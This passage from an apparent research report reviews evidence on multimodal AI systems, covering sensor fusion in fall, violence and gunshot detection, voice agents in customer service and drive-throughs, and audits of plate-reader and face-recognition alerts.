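The combined system detected more falls than the floor sensors alone, which would be impossible under a rule that required both sensor systems to detect each fall independently. It required only that the floor sensors register an impact, whereas the floor-only version also checked how the weight was spread. Of the eight falls it missed, four ended partly or wholly off the load sensors and four were slow collapses with little impact.

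### Four ways to combine inputs

Designers can merge raw signals, merge features, merge decisions or give everything to one model.

A system can merge raw signals before any analysis, for example by laying a thermal image over a colour image pixel by pixel. The two images must line up exactly, so if one arrives late, a moving person's heat appears beside the person's outline. If one is missing, the software receives a kind of picture it was never designed for. If the two conflict, they are already mixed by the time anyone could notice.

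To merge features, a separate network first reduces each input to a numerical summary, and another network interprets the summaries together. This copes better with sensors that run at different speeds, but the final network comes to depend on having both summaries. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) examined models that had learned from text and images and then received text alone. It attributes their loss of accuracy partly to the missing information and partly to the dependence between inputs that training creates. The size of the loss can also vary greatly with which input is missing. In *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (2026), three versions of an emotion estimator lost 8–34% of their score without sound, but 39–90% without video.

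Merging decisions is the easiest method to inspect because each detector produces its own result, a written rule combines the results, and any disagreement appears in the log. If one sensor fails, the "either" rule keeps working with lower recall, while the "both" rule stops raising alarms. Late data can cause subtler errors. The system built by Jacob and colleagues paired each new camera reading with the latest floor reading it had received, which might have been taken slightly earlier.

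According to *CAD* (2026), a single model that takes in all the inputs arranges the numerical codes for sound and video along a shared timeline. It has no written rule for missing or contradictory inputs, so the result depends on what it learned in training.

*Edge-Efficient Two-Stream Multimodal Architecture for Non-Intrusive Bathroom Fall Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several fall-detection methods on the same data, about three hours of staged falls and ordinary movements recorded in a mock-up bathroom with radar and a floor vibration sensor.

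| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration alone | 92.1% | 88.7% | 81.4% |
| Radar alone | 86.7% | 74.3% | 89.5% |
| Simple merging of features | 92.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Averaging of the two scores | 91.5% | 90.5% | 81.2% |
| The researchers' own design | 96.1% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

The two simple methods of combining radar and vibration data were no more accurate than the vibration sensor alone. The researchers' design did better because it compares the two streams moment by moment and can link a collapse on the radar to the thud that follows. Radar alone still found slightly more falls than this design.

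Small faults lowered recall only slightly. In a separate breakdown of the results, a delay of 150 milliseconds between the sensors lowered recall from 86.1% to 84.2%, and deleting 30% of the vibration data lowered it to 84.5%. Losing 30% of the radar frames made almost no difference. Recall was much lower when other events resembled falls to both sensors. The system found only 64% of the real falls in recordings that included heavy objects being dropped, compared with 92% in recordings of normal walking.

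### Which input a model believes

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how individual models handle conflicts between sound and picture by asking them to describe what they saw and heard in 500 videos, half of which had swapped soundtracks. An AI judge scored the sound descriptions from Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, at 60% when sound and picture matched and 23% when they conflicted. The model had registered the right sounds internally, since its internal codes scored 61% when the researchers decoded them. Its descriptions of sound improved when the researchers kept later stages of processing from using the picture.

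This weakness matters for surveillance because a microphone is most useful for events outside the camera's view. In an example from the paper, a siren sounds off camera while a car and a dog are visible but silent. A model with this bias reports an engine and barking and leaves out the siren. The bias can also make one piece of evidence look like two, as when a model reports the sound of a blow only because the video shows a raised arm.

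The bias toward the picture persists even when the question is explicitly about sound. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) combined pictures and sound from different clips, such as a cello on screen and a trumpet on the soundtrack. In two families of models, the picture influenced answers about the sound roughly as much as the sound did. Training on mismatched clips, with answers that matched the sound, cut the picture's share of the influence by 60% and raised the share of answers that followed the sound in conflicting cases by 13.7 percentage points.

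Models also fail to detect missing sound. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) reports that the tested models, given a muted video of a cello, still answered as if the cello could be heard. A model may likewise describe sounds from a dead microphone, so an operator should have separate software check that the microphone works.

Larger models handle contradictions much better, though not as well as people. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi et al., 2026) tested models on more than 3,300 questions that required them to combine text, sound, images and video or to resolve contradictions between them. People answered 88.6% correctly, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2% and the open model Qwen3-Omni 44.0%. An earlier Gemini model had generated the questions, which may have favoured Google's models. Some of the hardest questions used videos that clearly showed what caused an event while a voice confidently blamed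 something else. Models answered 33% of these correctly on average. A surveillance agent could face the same problem if a bystander shouts that someone has a gun but the camera shows a phone.

For some contradictory questions, less information is better. *AVI-Bench* (2026) reports that most models improved when the researchers removed the misleading input.

### Violence detection with and without sound

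Sound helps detectors recognise violence. In *AViS-Mamba*, Senadeera, Kollias and Slabaugh (2026) trained systems on two collections of violent and harmless clips. NTU-CCTV contains footage from surveillance and mobile cameras, and DVD also includes media footage. The table shows the most accurate system of each kind.

| | NTU-CCTV | DVD |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 72.8% | 62.6% |
| Video only | 84.0% | 71.8% |
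| Both | 88.6% | 75.7% |

These are specialised detectors, not language models. On the 582 DVD test clips, the combined system made 141 errors, compared with 163 for a video-only version. In one clip, the sound of gunshots revealed violence that the picture didn't show. In another, two people were visibly hitting each other, but wind noise and gaps in the sound turned a correct detection into a miss.

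The researchers had removed clips with missing, silent or dubbed sound. When they tested their system on all 661 DVD clips, accuracy was almost unchanged at 75.2%, but the published scores imply that recall was only about 55%, compared with 73% on the selected clips. The false-alarm rate fell from about 22% to 10%. Only 19 of the extra clips were violent, too few to explain the fall in recall, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

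Testing on unfamiliar footage lowered scores by more than adding sound had raised them. A system trained on the DVD dataset scored 69.6% on NTU-CCTV, 19 points below the one trained on NTU-CCTV itself. Many surveillance cameras record no sound, so their operators can't expect any gain from it.

### Fall detection in an occupied home

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a system that looks for falls and acts on its own conclusion. A thermal camera and a microphone run all the time in one room. When they pick up sound and movement together, or a very large movement, the system sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model reports a fall, a loudspeaker plays the question "Are you okay?". Junca and Junca work for Senecta, the company developing the system.

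Researchers replayed recordings from eight days in September 2026 through the system. The recordings contained 76 hours of ordinary life, as well as staged falls and other tests. The researchers compared Gemini with a detector trained on laboratory falls and with a simple rule that flags a sudden descent.

| | Visible falls detected | Hidden falls detected | False alarms in ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|
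| Gemini, instructions in use | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini, one sentence removed | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 73 |
| Trained detector | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 | 45 of 395 |
| Descent rule | 7 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 76 of 395 |

In the laboratory, the trained detector found every fall and the descent rule found 94% of them, each with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In the home, the detector would have raised 14 false alarms a day and the descent rule 24. Gemini raised none in 76 hours, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to 1.2 a day.

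In the sentence that made such a difference, the developers told Gemini that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. They had added it because the camera stood behind a bed and an earlier version reported falls it couldn't see. Without the sentence, Gemini found nearly all the staged falls but also reported a fall both times someone lay down on purpose. Accepting those false alarms to detect more falls seems a good trade-off for a system that only asks whether the person is all right.

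The microphone helped most when the camera couldn't see the landing. With the earlier instructions, Gemini detected 10 of the 15 hidden falls with sound and 5 without it. But because sound and movement are both required, a quiet, slow collapse may never reach the model. The study did not measure how often this happens.

Wearable sensors aren't affected by blocked views, but their laboratory results are no more reliable. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a device with motion and heart-rate sensors that correctly classified all 105 simulated falls and ordinary activities performed by seven people. Junca and Junca cite a test on 29 real falls, in which 13 detection methods using motion sensors found an average of 57% of the falls and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

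### Gunshot detectors that use sound and infrared

Gunshot detectors that rely on sound alone can mistake other loud noises for shots. The Security Industry Association's *Speeding Response When Shots Are Fired* (2026) mentions fireworks, construction work and vehicle backfires. Some detectors therefore also look for the muzzle flash, the burst of hot gas that leaves the barrel with the bullet.

The patent *Cable-free gunshot detection* (2022) describes a device that continuously stores recent infrared readings. When its microphone picks up a loud sound like a gunshot, it searches the stored readings for a matching flash. It has to look back because light arrives almost instantly, while sound takes about 58 milliseconds to travel 20 metres.

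The "both" rule, which requires a bang and a flash together, works well when few other events produce both. A fire alarm may be an exception. Fowler and Onofrio (2020) warn in another patent, *Gunshot detection within an indoor environment*, that its flashing light can cause false detections. The rule can also miss shots, since a sensor may pick up the sound of a shot from round a corner but not the flash.

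The manufacturer Shooter Detection Systems (2023) advertises a detection rate of 99.9% and less than one false alert per 5 million hours of sensor use. Most of those hours are presumably quiet, so the figure doesn't show how the detector responds to slammed doors or fire alarms. At the advertised limit, a building with 200 sensors would have a false alert about every three years. If one such building in a thousand had a shooting each year, there would be about 350 false alerts for every real one. The company's *SDS Indoor Product Spec* (2023) says its system has no human in the loop.

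### Whole agents that act on several kinds of input

A customer with a faulty router might point a phone camera at it while explaining the problem. The agent would have to connect her words with the blinking lights, check her account and decide whether to send a replacement. Published tests of agents on live calls like this are lacking.

The closest substitute for a live test is *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 100 tasks, 67 of them in customer service, using document, image, sound and video files. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. The best of 15 models passed 41% of the tasks, compared with 94% for people, and no model passed more than 20% of the hard customer-service tasks. The agents could study the files for as long as they needed, whereas a live caller might move the camera or describe the wrong light.

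*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to live use. The agents receive a spoken request, the other sounds in the room and a picture or video, and then operate devices in a simulated home. The 16 models did well when the speaker named the device, but much worse with requests such as "Turn that off", where the agent has to see what the person is pointing at, or "Silence that humming noise", where it has to locate a sound. A customer service agent faces the same difficulty when someone with a router problem says "this light keeps flashing".

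No comparable test exists for a surveillance agent that combines video, sound and door-sensor readings and then decides whether to call the police. The violence detectors only classify clips, and the fall study evaluated the model's verdicts but not the spoken check-in or what followed it.

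## Field data and surveys on customer-service voice agents

Unlike simulated calls, field data can capture what happens after the caller hangs up. For example, a customer may phone again a week later because a parcel went to the wrong house, or may open a takeaway bag and find fries instead of chilli. But many of the published figures come from companies that sell or use the agents, and companies count calls in different ways.

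### When a call counts as resolved

Suppose that an agent answers 1,000 calls. 200 callers hang up before it has finished, it hands 150 to employees, and it completes 650, of which 520 correctly. These invented figures support four different success rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that never reached an employee | (200 + 650) ÷ 1,000 | 85% |
| Completed calls, leaving out hang-ups | 650 ÷ 800 | 81% |
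| Completed calls, out of all calls | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| Correctly completed calls, out of all calls | 520 ÷ 1,000 | 52% |

The 85% figure measures what the industry calls containment or deflection, which counts a caller who gave up as a success. Calculating the 52% figure requires checking what the agent did.

At the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, the share of calls served by automation depends on whether unserved calls are counted. The agency's phone line offers automated services and a conversational chatbot that answers 74 common questions. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) describes an audit of the line's published figures, which a senator requested. In the year to September 2025, employees or automation served 68 million callers. Employees answered 9.3 million callers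 who had waited on hold and called back another 23.8 million, which leaves about 35 million for automation, or 51% of the callers served. A further 25 million calls ended without service because the caller gave up waiting, a callback failed or the lines were full. Including those calls in the total lowers automation's share to about 38%.

The auditors found the agency's published figures accurate, but the figures can still mislead. The agency reported an average wait of 13.3 minutes for June 2025, but callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The lower average counted callers who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. Until April 2025, the agency also counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so one call could count several times.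 This may partly explain why the system was credited with almost 2.9 million calls a month on average over the year, compared with the 1.6 million that AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reports for September. Call volume was also unusually high early in the year.

The agency's figures for "handled" calls don't show how many callers got the right answer. Of the callers who answered a survey after speaking to an employee, 87% said the first contact had resolved their issue. Callers who dealt only with automation did not get this survey, and the inspector general did not audit the phone platform. KFF Health News describes a call by John McGing, a former agency employee who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later reclaim. The chatbot kept giving him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person.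 If he had hung up on the chatbot, his call would not have been among the 25 million counted as unserved, because the agency counts callers as giving up only if they hang up while waiting for an employee.

### Experiments with real customers

The closest field experiment on real phone calls predates today's language-model agents. *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied a large telecom company that replaced its traditional automated phone menu with a voice system. At first, callers spent longer with the voice system and asked for a human more often, but both effects faded. Complaints fell and stayed lower. For simple requests, they fell among both new and experienced users, but for complex requests, they seemed to fall only after customers had some practice with the system. Complaints and requests for a human both rose when the system failed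 to recognise a caller's speech.

Complaints measure errors better than a rating at the end of the call, because a customer can still complain when the wrong bill arrives a month later. But the voice system was compared only with a phone menu, which many callers dislike, so the result doesn't show that it made fewer mistakes than an employee would have.

A randomised trial at Alibaba compared an AI agent with employees, but in typed chats, so it did not test for mishearing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise a language-model agent and left 345 to handle every chat themselves. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up less than a tenth of the total.

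The agent shortened chats, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle. It had little effect on repeat contacts, defined as a customer coming back about the same issue within seven days. Both measures are incomplete. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and a customer whose refund has gone missing may take more than seven days to notice. Repeat contacts also followed 43% of all chats in the trial, so many of them may have had nothing to do with an error.

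Handoffs worked well when the agent couldn't solve a problem, but less well when they happened because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Reports of handoff rates should therefore include the share of handed-over customers whose problem the worker solved.

### Voice ordering at drive-through restaurants

Drive-through restaurants have tested voice agents on a large scale. The setting is noisy, but the task is easier than a bank call because the agent doesn't have to verify anyone's identity. Customers can also spot errors within minutes by comparing the food with what they asked for.

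McDonald's began testing an ordering system from IBM in 2021 and tried it at more than 100 US restaurants. It ended the partnership in 2024 after the system struggled with accuracy and customers' requests, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). Customers' videos of botched orders spread widely, but they can't show how common such orders were.

In 2024, Taco Bell used voice AI in more than 100 restaurants and said that accuracy had improved and waits had shortened, according to *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024). A year later, after two million orders, employees were still monitoring nearly every order, ready to step in, according to *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (McGraw Hill, 2025). Any accuracy figure from such a restaurant therefore measures the agent and the employee together.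 *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reported that the chain had expanded the system to more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026.

Intouch Insight, an outside company that sends mystery shoppers to pose as customers, found in 2025 that employees had to intervene in 22% of orders led by AI. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* breaks this down by chain: 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The article reads like an advertisement for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, but Hi Auto did not collect the data. If the 120 visits were split evenly among the three chains, employees intervened in about one order at Bojangles, 12 at Taco Bell and 13 at Wendy's. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, though Bojangles might have an easier menu.

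The shoppers returned in June and July 2026 and made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) reports that order accuracy at these restaurants rose from 82.5% in 2025 to 90.8%. A companion page, Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), adds that they were more accurate than employee-led ordering at the same chains, after being less accurate in 2025. With 120 visits a year, a change this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

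The 90.8% must include orders that employees took, so it does not measure the accuracy of the AI alone. The AI took part in 92 of the 120 orders and completed 77 from beginning to end. The percentage corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of orders out of 92 or 77 gives it. The AI's accuracy on the 77 orders it completed alone could be anywhere from 86%, if all 11 wrong orders were among them, to 100%, if none were. Some of the errors may also have been the kitchen's, because shoppers judged the food they received and not the order on the screen.

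The 77 orders that the AI completed are 64% of all visits, or 84% of those in which the AI took part. But PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 drive-through report as finding that 40% of orders at the same three chains were completed without an employee's intervention, so the two counts must be based on different definitions.

The chains' own claims are even harder to interpret. McDonald's is now testing an ordering agent called Archy, built with Google. In June 2026, when Archy was running at five restaurants, a franchise owner wrote that 90% of orders had gone through "without human escalations", according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). By October the company claimed more than 90% accuracy. These are different measures, since an order can go through without an employee and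 still be wrong. Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain whose agent takes 1.1 million orders a month, said the share of orders needing staff halved between January and December 2026. That could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. The drop could also come from the agent keeping some difficult orders that it used to pass to a person.

McDonald's also plans to weigh bags before they leave the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The scales should catch a missing burger but probably not a misheard order, because a bag that matches the wrong order will have the expected weight.

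### Who pays for the mistakes

In the cases above, customers at first had to deal with the consequences of the agents' errors. One of the mystery shoppers in 2026 asked for chilli instead of fries with a combo meal. The agent apparently kept the fries and added the chilli, so the shopper paid for an extra side. Sataua (2026), in *Who’s taking your fast food order?*, describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, ordered one pizza by phone, half pepperoni and half cheese. The AI assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas, however often he corrected it, and gave him no easy way to reach a person. He had to go to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that they later fixed.

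Mistakes like these are easier to notice than a wrong address in a bank's records. Public anecdotes about voice agents will therefore tend to feature pizza orders more than bank accounts, regardless of which the agents get wrong more often.

The best-known ruling on liability concerns a typed chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,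 and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, would also apply to a phone agent. Proof would be a bigger obstacle. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, but a caller usually has only a memory of what the agent said, and the company holds the recording. Many people would not bother to claim such a small sum.

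### What customers say in surveys

*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a 2026 poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. More than half had tried to get around a chatbot, and 43.9% of those had shouted "human" or "person" at a phone agent. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, and 30.4% did not trust it at all. The most common top complaint was a bot that doesn't understand the caller (25.9%), followed by long waits on hold (22.8%).

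These findings suit the sales pitch of a company that sells bots, since they suggest that existing systems are bad and a better one would be welcome. In the same poll, 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Respondents were judging a hypothetical product whose success rate they could never observe for themselves.

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on customer service but doesn't sell phone agents, found similar reluctance in a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers. 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and the most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. This agreement makes it less likely that Parloa's result is due to its sponsorship. However, Gartner's survey is three years old, and the agents have improved a great deal since.

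Neither survey can measure how often agents make mistakes. People remember their worst calls, may not distinguish a language-model agent from an old phone menu, and can't report errors they didn't notice. They may also dislike an agent that works well, as the Alibaba trial suggests.

The surveys are more useful for interpreting companies' handoff figures. If many callers demand a human as soon as they hear a machine, some handoffs reflect the caller's impatience rather than the agent's failure. The callers who stay with the agent probably have simple requests or more patience, so its success rate on completed calls is likely higher than it would be for all callers.

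### Satisfied customers with wrong orders

The drive-through visits hint that satisfaction can hide errors among real customers, as it did among the electricity company's simulated callers. Overall satisfaction in Intouch Insight's 2026 visits was 94.2%, or 113 of 120 shoppers. Only seven were not satisfied, but 11 received a wrong order, so at least four were satisfied despite the error. The shoppers had to fill in a questionnaire about accuracy, and ordinary customers, who have no such reason to check, might miss more errors. Some of the errors may have been trivial, such as a missing sachet of ketchup. Shoppers can also be satisfied despite employees' mistakes. In the main study of 13 chains, 89.3% of orders were accurate and satisfaction was 93.8%.

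McDonald's executives have said that customers are more satisfied at restaurants testing Archy than at the average McDonald's. This is weak evidence that Archy gets more orders right, partly because the restaurants in the test may have been better than average before it began.

Companies that record their calls could measure the hidden errors. An auditor would listen to a random sample of calls, including those that the caller abandoned or the agent handed over, and compare each recording with what the agent saved. With 1,000 calls and an error rate of 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the company also published how many of the affected customers had given a good rating, anyone could see how often satisfaction scores miss mistakes. The company would have to follow the same accounts for a month or two to catch reversed changes and late complaints.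 Employees mishear addresses too, so the company could route some calls to them at random to find out whether the agent makes more mistakes than they do.

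## Audits of surveillance systems in use

Auditing a surveillance system means checking each of its alerts against what was really there. Police departments, city auditors and privacy regulators have done this for cameras that read number plates, recognise faces or look for weapons, and for microphones that pick up gunshots.

Nearly all of the audited systems alert people and leave the action to them. Two findings should still apply to agents built on language models. Precision falls when the events being detected are rare, and wrong records lead to wrong actions, since an agent that consults an outdated list will act on it just as a police officer would. The audits' error rates don't apply to these agents, which make different mistakes. Many of the audits also count errors that staff caught in time but that an agent acting alone would have acted on.

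### What an audit can count

An auditor who checks every alert can calculate the system's precision. Recall is much harder to calculate, because nobody keeps a list of the events that raised no alert. In the earlier car park example, the detector at its middle threshold flagged about 1,000 clips a day and did not flag about 999,000, one of which showed a weapon. An auditor who watched 10,000 of the unflagged clips would have about a 1% chance of finding the one with the weapon.

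Auditors can measure misses better by planting known cases. In a 2023 test of police face recognition, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, put about 400 volunteers on a watch list and sent them past the cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the system missed 11% of them. Auditors can also compare alerts with independent records, such as hospital admissions for gunshot wounds. Most of the audits below did neither, so they show little about misses.

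Precision is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a correct alert. A camera may read a license plate correctly but match it to a car that the police stopped looking for last week.

### Two reviews of number-plate cameras

A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates that the police want to find. The Roseville Police Department in California has published figures for 1,427 alerts from Flock Safety cameras about stolen or felony vehicles. The software misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and matched it correctly in 416. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

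The department credits its checks, which begin with a dispatcher comparing the photograph with the listed plate and asking the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers must then find the car, read the plate themselves and confirm it with the dispatcher. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, the alerts date from 2023 and 2024. That works out to about two a day, few enough to check each one. Jalopnik adds that the cameras also failed to flag some wanted vehicles.

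Flock blames the errors on Roseville's unusual set-up. The city photographs cars only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces, which Flock says makes the cameras less accurate (TechSpot, *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, 2026). Flock also pointed to older hardware and to cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than usual (Carscoops, 2026). These are plausible causes of blurred plates, but showing how much they matter would require testing Roseville's set-up and a standard one on the same road.

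Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%, and even 99% would be compatible with Roseville's result. In an invented example, cameras read 1,000,000 plates, 20 of them wanted, and misread 1%. If one in 200 of the 10,000 misread plates happens to match an entry on the hot list, the system raises 50 false alerts and about 20 correct ones, so 71% of its alerts are misreads. A company's figure for plates read correctly and a police department's figure for wrong alerts can therefore both be right.

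Misreads can also affect the same person repeatedly. TechSpot reports that the cameras misread a Roseville driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8, and that a supervisor joked about having memorised the plate.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from license plate cameras in about 1,500 patrol cars in August and September 2025. Officers received about 50,000 alerts, many of them duplicates, for 5,911 different plates. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. The inspector general explains that a plate can stay on a hot list after the owner gets the car back if nobody updates the record promptly. The police department blamed delays by other agencies and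 by owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

The inspector general did not count stops, although 404 Media and TechSpot both reported that the police had pulled over 161 innocent people. The number of innocent people stopped could be lower, since officers may have cleared some cars by looking up the record. It could also be higher, because the data left out alerts from roof-mounted cameras and the software recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer selected nothing.

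Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives another doubtful figure, an error rate of 32.3%, which is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and the 337 stolen cars that police recovered. This leaves out 4,575 alerts with no recorded action, and nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. The article also blames Flock, but the alerts came from cameras made by Axon. Los Angeles did let its agreement with Flock lapse in July 2026, but the police department's chief information officer cited concerns about data, privacy, security and sharing.

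The two reviews can't show which city has the more accurate system. Roseville counted misread plates and published no figure for outdated records, while Los Angeles did the reverse. They do show why a check that works for one error fails for the other:

| Check | Misread plate | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the photograph with the listed plate | Catches it | Plates match |
| Read the plate on the car | Catches it | Plates match |
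| Ask the listing agency whether it still wants the car | Doesn't detect the misread | Catches it if the agency has up-to-date information |

In the Los Angeles cases, more careful reading, another camera or a better model would only have made the officers surer that they had found the listed car. Phone agents have the same weakness. Reading an address back to the caller corrects a mishearing, but the simulated electricity company's agents heard their callers correctly and still repeated a zero balance that left out a missed instalment.

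Expiry dates help remove outdated hot-list records. Entries that Los Angeles officers make by hand lapse after three days, but those made by the county sheriff's department do not expire automatically. A short limit protects an owner who has recovered her car from being stopped, but it misses a car that is still stolen on the fourth day.

The mistake matters because officers often treat the car as dangerous. The alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, so they have to look it up. Of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest, 46 involved high-risk tactics, in which officers typically draw their guns and order people out of the car.

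Records can also be wrong from the start. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a motoring journalist whose test car had the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. Another New Jersey plate had been reported stolen, but the police record left out its two small middle digits, so the hot list contained only "34 DTM", according to Techdirt's *Expansion Of Flock Camera Systems Is Leading To Even More False Positives* (2026). Four other cars in Minnesota matched the entry that week. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an explanation that the system reports partial matches on purpose, because police sometimes have only part of a plate. An officer could have noticed the extra digits on the journalist's car, but could not have told from the entry whether they ruled the car out.

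The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, keeps a list of wrongful stops linked to plate readers. These stops have recurred, in several states and for several reasons, but the list doesn't include the number of correct alerts, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Roseville's checks also depend on having few alerts. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to a police report described in *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, an article on the motoring site Guessing Headlights. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they couldn't respond to them. Many of the alerts may be repeated sightings of the same car, but spending one minute on each would still take a dispatcher about 50 hours a day.

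### Face recognition in shops and on streets

Face recognition systems use a watch list of photographs instead of a hot list. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried face recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024 to detect people who had previously behaved in seriously harmful ways there. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone approached the customer. In June 2025, the country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, published the findings of an inquiry into the trial.

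London's Metropolitan Police use the technology from vans parked on busy streets. The table compares the supermarket trial with the force's own figures for the year to September 2025.

| | New Zealand supermarkets | London police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 226 million | about 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 1,742 | just over 2,000 |
| Alerts that were false or that staff did not confirm | 534 | 10 |
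| Precision | 69% | over 99% |
| Scans per false or unconfirmed alert | about 423,000 | about 310,000 |
| Scans per correct alert | about 187,000 | about 1,500 |

The London police system had much higher precision than the supermarket system, even though it raised slightly more false alerts per face scanned. This is mostly because people on the watch list appeared more often in the police scans, about once in every 1,500, compared with once in every 187,000 at the supermarkets. The comparison is rough because the supermarkets counted repeated scans of the same customer, the watch lists differed in length, and some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts may have been correct. Still, precision measured in a police operation clearly can't be assumed to hold in a shop.

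Employees in Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial in New Zealand didn't catch every error, and the company recorded nine misidentifications. In the best-known case, staff in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for a barred shoplifter and told her to leave, although she offered identification. Foodstuffs called it human error and later raised the matching threshold from 90% to 92.5%. Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of safeguards such as deleting almost all the scans within a minute. He was less satisfied with the evidence on bias, since nobody had tested the software specifically on New Zealand's population.

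Eight of London's ten false alerts concerned Black people, and the police regard the numbers as too small to demonstrate bias. Whether they are right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half were Black, but about 0.2% of the time if 30% were.

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft in front of others. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also said the chain had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had filled the watch list with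 blurry pictures.

The FTC also identified false alerts from their times and locations, without re-examining the faces. Over five days, Rite Aid's system raised more than 900 alerts for a single listed person in more than 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. No one could have visited all those stores in five days, so most of the alerts had to be false, and software could have detected this at the time. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years.

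### Algorithmic video at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 let police forces, transport operators and towns test software that analysed video at large public events, including the 2024 Olympics. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, such as abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges and people in prohibited areas. It could alert staff but could not identify faces or act by itself.

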